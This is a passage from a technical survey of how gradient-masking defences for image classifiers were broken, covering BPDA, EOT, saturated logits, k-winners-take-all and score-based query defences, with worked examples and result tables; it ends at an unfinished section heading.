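In practice the attacker transforms the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies the step to the untransformed image.

Athalye and colleagues generalised this to any component $c$ anywhere in a network. The attacker finds a differentiable function $s$ with $s(u)\approx c(u)$, runs $c$ on the forward pass, and uses the derivative of $s$ on the backward pass:

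$$\nabla_x\ell\approx J_{\text{before}}^{\top}\;J_s(u)^{\top}\;\nabla_v\ell(v)\big|_{v=c(u)}.$$

Here $u$ is the component's input, and $J_{\text{before}}$ covers the layers before it. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

An example with one pixel under 3-bit reduction shows how this works. Suppose the eight levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 255, at 0, 36.4, 72.9, 109.3, 145.7 and so on. The boundary between 109.3 and 145.7 is at 127.5. The pixel's clean value is 124, and the classifier's loss rises when the pixel gets brighter. The attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2.

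1. Ordinary PGD computes a gradient of zero and never moves the pixel.
2. BPDA rounds 124 to 109.3, finds a positive gradient there, and moves the pixel to 126.
3. The new value also rounds to 109.3. The loss hasn't changed, but the gradient is still positive, and the pixel moves to 128.
4. Now the pixel rounds to 145.7. A change of 4 in the image has become a change of 36.4 in what the classifier receives, more than four times the budget.

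The same example shows why the real component has to stay in the forward pass. Take a second pixel with a clean value of 109. Every value the budget allows, from 101 to 117, rounds to 109.3, so the attacker cannot change what the classifier receives for this pixel. An attack that used the identity in both directions would push the pixel to 117 and treat the eight-unit change as progress, even though the real defence removes it. It would also evaluate the first pixel's gradient at 128, a value the classifier never receives. Athalye and colleagues found that using a stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against the thermometer encoding defence and useless against the purifier PixelDefend.

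Rounding blocks part of the perturbation. With eight levels and a budget of 8, about 44% of the possible pixel values are close enough to a boundary to cross it, and the attacker can't affect the rest. But an ImageNet picture has so many pixels that 44% of them is more than enough for an attack.

### EOT: averaging over the defence's randomness

Against a random transformation, the attacker knows the distribution $T$ but not the draw. A sensible aim is then to raise the average loss,

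$$H(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\ell(t(x))\big].$$

The distribution does not depend on $x$, so the gradient can move inside the average, just as the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The attacker estimates it from $m$ draws:

$$\nabla H(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x\,\ell(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x\,\ell(t_j(x)).$$

PGD then uses the sign of this average instead of the sign of a single gradient, and takes new random draws at every step. If the transformation is non-differentiable as well as random, BPDA approximates each gradient in the sum.

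Athalye and colleagues first reproduced Guo and colleagues' results on an Inception-v3 network, where the strongest transformations kept over 60% accuracy. They then attacked each transformation separately, needing only EOT for cropping, only BPDA with the identity for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both for total variance minimisation and quilting. The attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% and always produced the wrong class that the attackers had picked at random, which is harder than causing just any error.

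The attackers used the smallest budget in the original evaluation, a perturbation whose ℓ2 length is 0.01 times that of the image. Their text also gives this as a root-mean-square change of 0.05, but their summary table gives 0.005. The table is probably right, because typical pixel values are around 0.5, and 0.01 times that is 0.005. The designers of the quilting defence pointed out that it might be more robust against an attacker who lacks full information about the quilting process. Their paper had made a stronger claim, arguing that such transformations would be hard to attack even for someone who knew them.

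### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, started from a theory about why adversarial examples exist. If a network behaves almost linearly, many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in its output. Their defence tries to break this linearity by replacing each colour value $x$ between 0 and 1 with $l$ digits:

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }x>k/l,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

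With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.68 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits, so the gradient is zero. The designers therefore built their own attack on the digits, LS-PGA, and also used it for adversarial training. They reported 79.16% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where the previous best was 50.00%.

Their own results showed one of the five signs of gradient masking: a black-box attack was stronger than a white-box attack. Adversarial examples made on a different model, an adversarially trained network without the encoding, reduced accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA, which had full access to the defended model, reduced it only to 80%.

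For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced the step in each digit with a ramp:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

For 0.68 this gives 0.58, 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18, 0.08 and four zeros. Rounding every value up recovers the code 1111110000. (The paper prints "floor", which would turn every digit into zero.) On the backward pass the pixel receives the sum of the gradients for the six digits that are switched on. This approximation is crude, but the direction it gave was good enough. For example, a permitted rise from 0.68 to 0.71 would switch on the seventh digit, but the ramp for that digit is flat at 0.68 and contributes nothing.

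With a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), a network that used the encoding without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA. BPDA reduced this to 0%, and to 1% with half the budget. With adversarial training added, accuracy was 80% under LS-PGA and 30% under BPDA. Adversarial training alone keeps 47% at the same budget, so the encoding lowered accuracy by 17 points, although the LS-PGA result had suggested a gain of 33.

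The encoding may not account for the whole 17-point loss. Networks learn to resist the attack used in training, and LS-PGA was a weak one. Training the encoded network against BPDA might have recovered some of the loss, though the result for the network without adversarial training gives little reason to expect the encoding to help.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, left the classifier untouched and added two random steps before it. The defence enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros. Counting every size and position gives

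$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(331-r+1)^2=12{,}528$$

patterns. The defence costs almost nothing to run. It cut accuracy on clean images by at most 2.7 points, and combined with an adversarially trained network it came second of 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

Both steps are differentiable, so randomness was the only obstacle. Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attack would consider all the patterns at once, but called this "computationally impossible". They instead tried attacks on the network alone, with one fixed pattern, and with 21 fixed patterns together, then tested the resulting images on the defence with new random patterns.

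The results for Inception-v3 strongly hinted that the defence was weaker than it appeared. The Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, left 97.4% accuracy when it used one pattern and 62.9% when it used 21. On those 21 patterns it left only 0.6%, so it had found perturbations that fitted them and not the others. The lowest accuracy, 32.8%, came from a single-step attack with a budget of 10/255. A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is another of the five signs, although the comparison is loose because the Carlini–Wagner attack stops at a small perturbation and the single-step attack uses its whole budget.

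An attacker needs only a representative sample of the 12,528 patterns. Athalye and colleagues applied EOT with new patterns at every step and limited the perturbation to 0.031, which is smaller than 10/255. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

Attackers have since adopted random resizing and padding. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of attacks that carry over from one model to another, describes the Diverse Inputs Method, which computes gradients on randomly resized and padded images. The resulting examples transfer better to networks the attacker has never seen.

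### Was the averaging necessary?

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested the usual explanation of these results, which for several years had been that random defences defeat ordinary PGD and that EOT succeeds because it computes the correct gradient. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, they reran the published attacks with one random draw per step and counted any wrong class as a success.

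| Defence | With EOT: steps × draws | Success | Without EOT: steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues' resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

Against resizing and padding, an attack using 200 gradient computations worked as well as one using 30,000, though it can have covered at most 200 of the 12,528 possible resizing and padding patterns. The original evaluation's mistake was to fix its patterns in advance, and drawing a new pattern at each step was enough to correct it.

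Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack already averages over the defence's randomness as it takes its steps. Suppose a pixel's gradient is positive for 60% of random draws and negative for the other 40%. In 25 single-draw steps, the pixel moves the right way about 15 times and the wrong way about 10, for a net gain of five steps. Averaging 25 draws first gives the right sign about 85% of the time, but the attacker gets only one step for the same computation. Many steps can therefore replace the averaging, as long as each is small compared with the perturbation budget. Against a defence that rotates images by up to 90 degrees either way, 50 single-draw steps and ten steps with five draws each both succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images tested, with a budget of 8/255.

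If plain PGD with a new random draw at each step breaks a random defence, the randomness was not much of an obstacle. Gao and colleagues found that EOT helps once a defence is random enough, and they do not recommend dropping it.

### When the stand-in is a poor match

BPDA depends on finding a differentiable function that approximates the component. Rounding is a step function, but its output stays close to its input, so the attacker can use the gradient of the identity function instead. If a component's output changed unpredictably with every change to the input, as a cryptographic hash does, BPDA would have nothing to approximate it with. An attacker who faces such a component has to avoid it, use a search without gradients, or transfer examples from another model.

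The transformed image also has to resemble the original pixel by pixel. If a crop moves a detail 40 pixels to the left, the identity approximation assigns that detail's gradient to the wrong place in the original image.

The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT, 2019) shows how much this can distort an evaluation. The defence applies a random selection of image transformations in random order, and its designers tested it using BPDA with small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and compared attacks with different backward passes. Every attack used PGD with EOT, 40 steps and a budget of 16/255.

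| Backward pass | Accuracy, BaRT with 26 transformations | Accuracy, 21 differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Learned stand-ins (identity for a few) | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for everything | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients, with learned stand-ins only where none exist | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The learned stand-ins did worse than the identity, which required no training. In the right-hand column no stand-in was necessary, and using the learned ones anyway overstated robustness by 39 points. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several causes. The learned stand-ins could not copy a crop of a 224-by-224 image, because each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away. They had also been trained on untransformed images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. Finally,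 backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the transformations in a chain, so one bad derivative can spoil the whole gradient.

An evaluator should therefore use the exact gradient wherever there is one and BPDA only for the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues also recommend that designers of random-transformation defences use only differentiable transformations, so that others can test them properly. Guo and colleagues had given the opposite advice five years earlier.

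### When plain EOT is too noisy

BaRT's designers had not justified their choice of transformations, so its failure did not rule out a better random defence. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build one from 33 transformations. They replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions and used Bayesian optimisation, an automated search over settings, to make the defence as robust as they could.

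Plain EOT did badly against the resulting defence, reducing accuracy only from 89.04% to 70.79% on Imagenette with the same budget of 16/255. Its gradients were right on average but varied a great deal from draw to draw. For well-behaved problems, theory predicts an error of order $1/T+\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, where $\sigma$ measures that spread. The second term shrinks more slowly than the first, so a noisy attack can appear to have converged long before it has.

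Their improved attack reduced the noise in three ways:

- It averaged the logits over the draws before computing the loss, which was the gap between the best wrong class and the true one. Plain EOT computes a cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages afterwards.
- It gave more weight to the gradient that flows through a network's skip connections, a technique from attacks that transfer between models. A random defence resembles a collection of many models, and the attacker needs a perturbation that works on members it hasn't sampled.
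- It used an optimiser, AggMo, that combines several running averages of past gradients.

Accuracy fell to 6.34%. The optimiser alone would have brought it to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum to 51%.

AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, was the weakest of the three attacks even with EOT, leaving accuracy at 85.46%. It usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which against a random defence may be due to a single lucky random draw. A low AutoAttack success rate is therefore poor evidence that this type of defence is robust.

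*DRIFT*, a defence based on randomised filtering, reports over 50% robust accuracy on two ImageNet models under PGD and AutoAttack with BPDA and EOT, at 4/255 and 40 steps. JPEG compression and BaRT fell below 10% in the same tests. Those low scores are a useful check on the attack software, but a backward pass that suits JPEG may not suit *DRIFT*'s filters. Forty steps is also very few, since the improved attack by Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand before accuracy on their defence began to level off. *DRIFT* may be more robust than its predecessors, but its reported accuracy should count as a loose upper bound until someone runs a longer attack with less noise.

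On CIFAR-10 the tuned defence held up better. At 8/255 its accuracy under the improved attack was 29.91%, against 0% for an ordinary network. The random transformations may give some real protection, or a still better attack may exist. Adversarial training alone gave a higher accuracy of 45.30%, and adding the random transformations lowered this to 41.30%. On Imagenette, adding them lowered accuracy from 37.10% to 8.68%. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to the training attack, which had 50 steps and was too weak to produce the worst cases. Thermometer encoding had earlier run into the same problem.

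### Why random transformations protect so little

Gao and colleagues give a more general reason for these failures. Random transformations also make a classifier less accurate on clean images, so designers usually retrain it on transformed images until its accuracy recovers. But a classifier that gives the same answer whatever the transformation behaves as if there were no transformation, so the attacker can attack it like an ordinary network.

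They prove this for a small example. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier looks at the sign. If an attacker can move the number by ε, the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct is

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)},$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The defence adds a random shift with mean 1 and variance σ². Without retraining, the share becomes

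$$\frac{\Phi'(-\varepsilon)+\Phi'(2-\varepsilon)}{\Phi'(0)+\Phi'(2)},\qquad \Phi'(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

Retraining moves the decision threshold from 0 to 1 to compensate for the average shift. A majority vote over many draws then removes what is left of the randomness. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Still correct under attack, as a share of those correct before | Correct under attack, as a share of all inputs |
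|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The middle column uses Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness. On that measure, the defence helps at first but loses its advantage as the classifier adapts. The last column uses the ordinary definition of robust accuracy, and the defence never helps there. It appears to help in the middle column only because the random shift already makes the classifier get many vulnerable inputs wrong, which removes them from the count. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary of the work, attributes the observed robustness of such defences to these errors.

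In their experiments on Imagenette, robustness also fell as they fine-tuned a model on transformed images, so the effect isn't limited to the one-dimensional example. Guo and colleagues had found the reverse, that retraining greatly improved all their defences. Retraining helped their classifier recognise transformed images, but their attacker made the adversarial images on a different network and never attacked the retrained classifier directly.

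Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from their own cases that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled use for it. Randomised smoothing does have one, because its noise makes the certificate possible, and Gao and colleagues exempt it from their criticism.

They also accept that randomness can hinder a black-box attacker who has few queries, since noise in the answers makes it hard to tell whether a change helped. The attacker can still apply EOT by repeating each query and averaging the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested this against three earlier randomised defences, using a gradient-free attack with up to ten queries per step on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one defence and 70% against the other two. The paper's own defence, which scales the logits at random, still lowered the success rate by at least about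 45%. The attacker needed up to 10,000 queries per image instead of 1,000, which may be prohibitive if a service limits or charges for queries. If the paper's defence multiplies all the logits for an image by the same positive number, though, the highest-scoring class stays the same. The defence would then make adversarial examples harder to find for an attacker who relies on scores, without removing any of them.

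## Layers that hide the gradient inside a network

Input transformations leave the attacker an ordinary network to take gradients from, but a layer inside the network, or the arithmetic after its last layer, can also mask the gradient. Sometimes the attacker can leave that step out, because the scores fed into it already indicate the predicted class. This worked on an ensemble that uses error-correcting codes. It does not work on k-winners-take-all, an activation function used throughout the network, because the network's weights were trained with that function in place.

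### Error-correcting codes

An ordinary classifier has one logit per class, so an attacker may need to change only one of them. Verma and Swami's 2019 defence instead gives each class a codeword, a string of ones and zeros, and trains several networks to predict the bits. It then picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted bits. Its best version used 16-bit codewords, any two of which differ in eight places. To change the prediction from one class to another, an attacker has to flip most of those eight bits, and four separate networks produce the bits.

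Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, summarise the original claims for this defence. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images against an ordinary network and on 29% against a network using the codes. The defended network also tended to give its wrong answers a low probability, which might help users spot them.

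The clue that something was wrong was the accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, a budget at which the attacker can turn every image grey. Tramèr and colleagues looked in the code for whatever was stopping the attack. Each network's output went through a sigmoid, which squeezes a logit into the range from 0 to 1. The code combined the resulting bits into one score $a_k$ per class, took the logarithm of each score, and passed the logarithms to a softmax:

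$$\frac{\exp(\log a_k)}{\sum_j\exp(\log a_j)}=\frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

The exponential undoes the logarithm, so mathematically the pair only divides each score by the total. The cross-entropy loss then takes another logarithm. This chain would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about seven significant digits.

Suppose one network is confident that its bit is 1 and gives a logit of 20.

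1. The sigmoid of 20 is $1-2.1\times10^{-9}$. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so the computer stores exactly 1.
2. The derivative of a sigmoid with output $s$ is $s(1-s)$. The computer gets 1 × 0 = 0.
3. The chain rule multiplies this zero by the gradient of the logit with respect to the image. That gradient may be perfectly ordinary, but the product is zero.

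The true derivative is only $2.1\times10^{-9}$, but that would have been enough for PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, which uses only the gradient's sign. The rounding to 1 begins at a logit of about 17. One bit rounded this way removes only its own contribution to the gradient, but if every network is that confident, the attack has no gradient to follow. The logarithm adds a second problem, because it turns a class score of zero into minus infinity.

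Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm from the attack's calculation and replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which compares scores directly and doesn't need probabilities. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, and accepted a success at any of the 100 steps instead of only the last. That brought accuracy below 5%. They don't report separate results for removing the functions and changing the loss, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the first drop.

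Removing the sigmoids can change the classifier's prediction. Suppose two classes have the codewords 111 and 000, and an input produces logits of −2, −2 and 20. In the full defence, the sigmoids turn these into 0.12, 0.12 and 1.00, and the prediction is 000 because two of the three bits are close to 0. Without the sigmoids, the single large logit outweighs the other two and the prediction is 111. An evaluator therefore has to test adversarial examples found on the stripped version against the full defence, as with any surrogate.

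Zhang and colleagues broke the codes independently, with an attack that ignores the decoding altogether. If $t_i$ is +1 or −1 according to the target codeword and $z_i$ is the logit for bit $i$, the attack in essence minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2-\lambda\,\min\Big(\min_i\,t_i z_i(x+\delta),\;c\Big).$$

At each step it works on whichever bit disagrees most with the target, until every bit agrees by a margin $c$. The constant $\lambda$ balances success against the size of the perturbation. With a randomly chosen target class and 300 test images per dataset, the strongest settings gave these success rates:

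| Dataset | Code length | Attack on the bits | Carlini–Wagner attack on the class scores | Carlini–Wagner attack on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, 32 classes | 32 | 93.3% | 42.3% | 81.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16 | 72.3% | 57.6% | 78% |

The choice of target mattered most with the longest code, where attacks on the combined class scores failed on more than half of the images. These attacks look for a small perturbation and have no fixed budget, so the table can't be compared directly with the 5% figure, but it can be used to estimate what the codes themselves contribute. On CIFAR-10, the image quality that Zhang and colleagues report implies a perturbation about 20% larger than for the ordinary network, a real but small gain.

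The defence also stopped giving low confidence to adversarial examples when Zhang and colleagues raised $c$ from 0 to 5. The average probability of the wrong class on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.546 to 0.993, higher than the 0.908 that the defence gave to the right class on clean images. Output codes are still being developed, and *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning them. Any such design needs to be tested with an attack on the individual bits.

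### Defensive distillation

One of the first well-known defences had already failed in the same way. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) trained one network, then trained a second on the first one's output probabilities. During training, both networks divided their logits by a constant called the temperature before the softmax. The finished network skipped the division, so its logits reached the softmax many times larger than in training.

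The attack success rate on one network fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed this to the gradients shrinking by a factor of $10^{30}$. A gap of 69 between the top logit and the rest is enough to shrink them that much, since $e^{-69}$ is about $10^{-30}$. They also found that on one network an attacker had to change about 800% more input features on average, and took this as a sign of real robustness. But they measured it with an attack that relied on the shrunken gradients.

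In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner undid the effect by shrinking the logits before the softmax, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. With two other minor changes, the attack produced the chosen wrong digit on 96.4% of MNIST images and altered 4.7% of the pixels, about 37 out of 784. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they introduced three attacks that succeeded every time on networks with and without distillation. They also broke distillation by transferring high-confidence adversarial examples. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method, linked that method to gradient masking and proposed a variant.

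Large logits are not always the main obstacle, though. Tramèr and colleagues suspected the same problem as in distillation when they examined a defence that trains a network to place each image near a fixed centre for its class. Its logits are negative distances to those centres, and typically the largest was near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Dropping the softmax and directly minimising the distance to each wrong class's centre brought it below 0.5% at ε = 0.031. The suspicion about large logits was partly right, but an evaluator who stopped after rescaling them would have overestimated the defence's robust accuracy by about 18 points.

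### Saturation with no defence at all

The undefended networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* classify bubbles on a ballot as filled in or not, and their gradients also rounded to zero. For one mark, a ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the gradient was zero. For a similar-looking mark, it gave logits of 18.5 and −18.1, and the gradient was nonzero.

The researchers fixed this by using the difference between the two logits as the loss. Its derivative is 1 with respect to one logit and −1 with respect to the other, however large they are. They adapted it from a loss in AutoAttack, leaving out the division by a gap involving the third-largest logit because a two-class network has only two logits.

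They attacked two versions of ResNet-20, one of which had artificial borderline marks in its training data. Each row gives accuracy on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles under APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
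| With borderline marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

In the first row, accuracy rises as the attacker's budget grows, and in the third it stays at 100% even when the attacker may change every pixel completely. Both patterns are among the five signs of gradient masking. Attacking with the new loss showed that the first network had no robustness at any of these budgets. The second still classified every image correctly at 8/255, although a separate test with PGD had found a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 of its clean bubbles. Its gradients were masked too, but at small budgets the masking seems to have hidden little or no weakness. Telling a filled bubble from an empty one is easy, and a network that has never had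 to classify borderline marks can keep its decision boundary far from both.

Changing the loss by hand works once someone has noticed the problem. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) studies the problem more generally, covering attacks with and without a target class, before and after they succeed. It identifies underflow and rounding as key sources of error in the gradient of cross-entropy, and derives a scaling factor for the logits that keeps the error small. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rescaled loss produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss or AutoAttack's logit-based loss. Evaluators could use such a loss by default, which would prevent some of these failures before anyone has to diagnose them.

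### k-winners-take-all

Verma and Swami probably did not mean to hide the gradient. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, did. They doubted that anyone could eliminate adversarial examples without losing accuracy, and tried to make them hard to find instead. Their defence replaces the usual ReLU activation with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

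$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j&\text{if }y_j\text{ is among the }k\text{ largest elements of }y,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number $k$ is a fixed share of each layer's width, usually 10% or 20%. Suppose a layer keeps two values, and its three largest are 3.00, 1.52 and 1.51, so the third is set to zero. If a tiny change to the image raises the third to 1.53, the layer keeps it and sets the 1.52 to zero instead. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 4 and the third by −4, this change of 0.02 moves their joint contribution by 12.2, from 6.08 to −6.12. The jump may also change which values are kept in every later layer.

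Training also follows gradients, so Xiao and colleagues had to explain why such a network can learn. They prove that in a wide enough layer, even small changes to the input almost always alter the set of surviving values. Jumps are much rarer when the weights change. Different training images activate largely different sets of neurons, so a small weight update changes the pattern for only a few images, and the total loss over all images stays fairly smooth.

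They knew about BPDA and argued that it would fail. They knew of no smooth function that approximates the activation, and the errors of any such approximation would build up from layer to layer. Replacing the activation with ReLU would not help either, they argued, because many previously inactive neurons would start passing signals to weights that have never received them, producing a different and probably useless classifier.

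Without adversarial training, a ResNet-18 that kept 10% of its values reportedly had 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, compared with 0% for the ReLU version. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%. (Tramèr and colleagues quote the 50.7% as 50.0%.) When the network without adversarial training kept 20% of its values, its accuracy fell to about 4%. Xiao and colleagues took this as support for their theory, since keeping a smaller share makes the jumps larger. One would also expect this drop if the jumps only hindered the attack.

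They did check whether black-box attacks beat white-box ones, which would be a sign of masking, and found that they didn't. But every black-box attack they tried transferred examples from another network, and a weak black-box attack can't reveal masking. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that they did not consider an attacker who has the training data and can query the model. Tramèr and colleagues add that the white-box attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts.

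Over 400 steps of PGD, the loss went up and down without a reliable trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit along a random direction, for changes of up to 0.1% of the pixel range, about a thirtieth of the budget. Even over that distance, the curve consisted of nearly level stretches separated by abrupt jumps. The computed gradient is correct on each stretch but gives no information about the next jump.

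Their solution was to measure the slope over a wider area. The attacker adds random noise $\delta$ to the image, with a standard deviation σ of 8/255, and compares the loss on either side. With $M$ evaluations in pairs, the standard estimate of this kind is

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big].$$

The individual jumps average out, leaving the general trend of the loss across a region about as wide as the budget. Tramèr and colleagues say they plan to estimate gradients from finite differences like these, but the formula they print averages backpropagated gradients at the noisy points. The two methods can give different results for a function with jumps. If the loss were a single step from 0 to 1, the gradient would be zero at every noisy point, so the average would also be zero, but finite differences taken across the step would be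 nonzero. A k-winners-take-all network isn't completely flat between its jumps, so averaged gradients would carry some information, but less than finite differences would.

The attack used 20,000 random perturbations for each of its 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. It reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% with it. The ReLU network with adversarial training had kept 43.6% in the original tests, so the activation seems to have reduced robustness by about 43 points, although it had appeared to add about six. This is probably because the attack used during training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding. Jumps in the activation may also create adversarial examples, as Tramèr and colleagues suggest, by changing the answer at points where a smoother network would have been confidently right.

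The attack resembles EOT, but k-winners-take-all contains no randomness. The attacker adds noise only to smooth the loss. Although the method requires many evaluations, it is useful well beyond this defence because it needs neither a stand-in for the difficult layer nor knowledge of which layer is difficult.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning, an earlier defence that also switches off neurons, was much easier to break. Dhillon and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2018. It drops neurons at random in every layer, with probabilities that depend on the size of their activations, and scales up the remaining activations to compensate. Unlike k-winners-take-all, it can be applied to a network that is already trained, so the weights don't depend on it.

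The original evaluation took only one step, along the gradient for one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each. Their gradients also exploded, the opposite of what happens under saturation, because the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero. The likely source is the scaling, which divides each surviving activation by its probability of surviving, and that probability can be tiny for a weak neuron.

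With both problems fixed, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Under the ten-out-of-ten count that they also used for random resizing, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%. Ten gradients per step were enough, compared with 20,000 perturbations for k-winners-take-all. An evaluator who had fixed only the randomness or only the division might have concluded that the pruning worked.

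### Gradient confusion

A defence from 2026 hides the gradient from attackers who never see the network's insides. Many commercial classifiers return a probability for each class, and an attacker can estimate a gradient by changing the image slightly and watching the probabilities. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, add a wrapper that alters the returned probabilities and keeps the top class the same. Let $f$ be the gap between the two highest true probabilities, and $\tilde f$ the gap between the two highest returned ones. The wrapper looks for probabilities $\tilde p$ that solve

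$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \big\langle\nabla_x f,\nabla_x\tilde f\big\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|p-\tilde p\|_1\le\xi,$$

so that the slope the attacker measures points away from the true one. Solving this exactly is too hard, because the returned probabilities affect the gradient they are supposed to control. The wrapper therefore uses an approximation based on the original network's derivatives. It contains no randomness, and it adds about 15% to the running time.

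On CIFAR-10, six attack settings with up to 1,000 queries per image succeeded on 80–99% of images without the wrapper and on 1–39% with it. On ImageNet, the returned probabilities differed from the true ones by 0.58 on average, more than the limit ξ of 0.5, probably because the wrapper rescales them after the optimisation.

Javeri and colleagues also measured the angle between the true gradient and the one the attacker sees. Their theory works best if the angle is more than 90 degrees, so that the two point in roughly opposite directions. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle during an attack was 25 to 28 degrees. By their analysis, an attacker who tests small random changes would then misjudge about one in six or seven of them, and following the visible gradient would still mostly lead the right way. An angle that small doesn't obviously explain why so many attacks failed, and they say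 this comparison does not establish the cause.

Two adaptive attacks on a vision transformer did no better than the unmodified attack, if all three used the same budget. EOT, which averages ten answers per query, succeeded on 24% of ImageNet images, and Pendulum, which reverses direction when it stops making progress, succeeded on 30%. The unmodified attack had succeeded on 34% with an ℓ∞ budget. EOT could hardly have helped, because a deterministic wrapper gives the same answer all ten times, so repeating the query only uses up queries.

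The paper reports no attack with more than 1,000 queries, no transfer attack and no attempt to reconstruct the true probabilities from the returned ones. It also reports no white-box test, which is reasonable because it claims protection only against attackers who rely on scores. Anyone with the weights could ignore the wrapper and take gradients from the logits beneath it, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the error-correcting codes. The most informative missing test is an attack that uses only the predicted class. The wrapper never changes that class, so the attack would face the undefended network.

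## A generative classifier in which one of four score terms decided the answer

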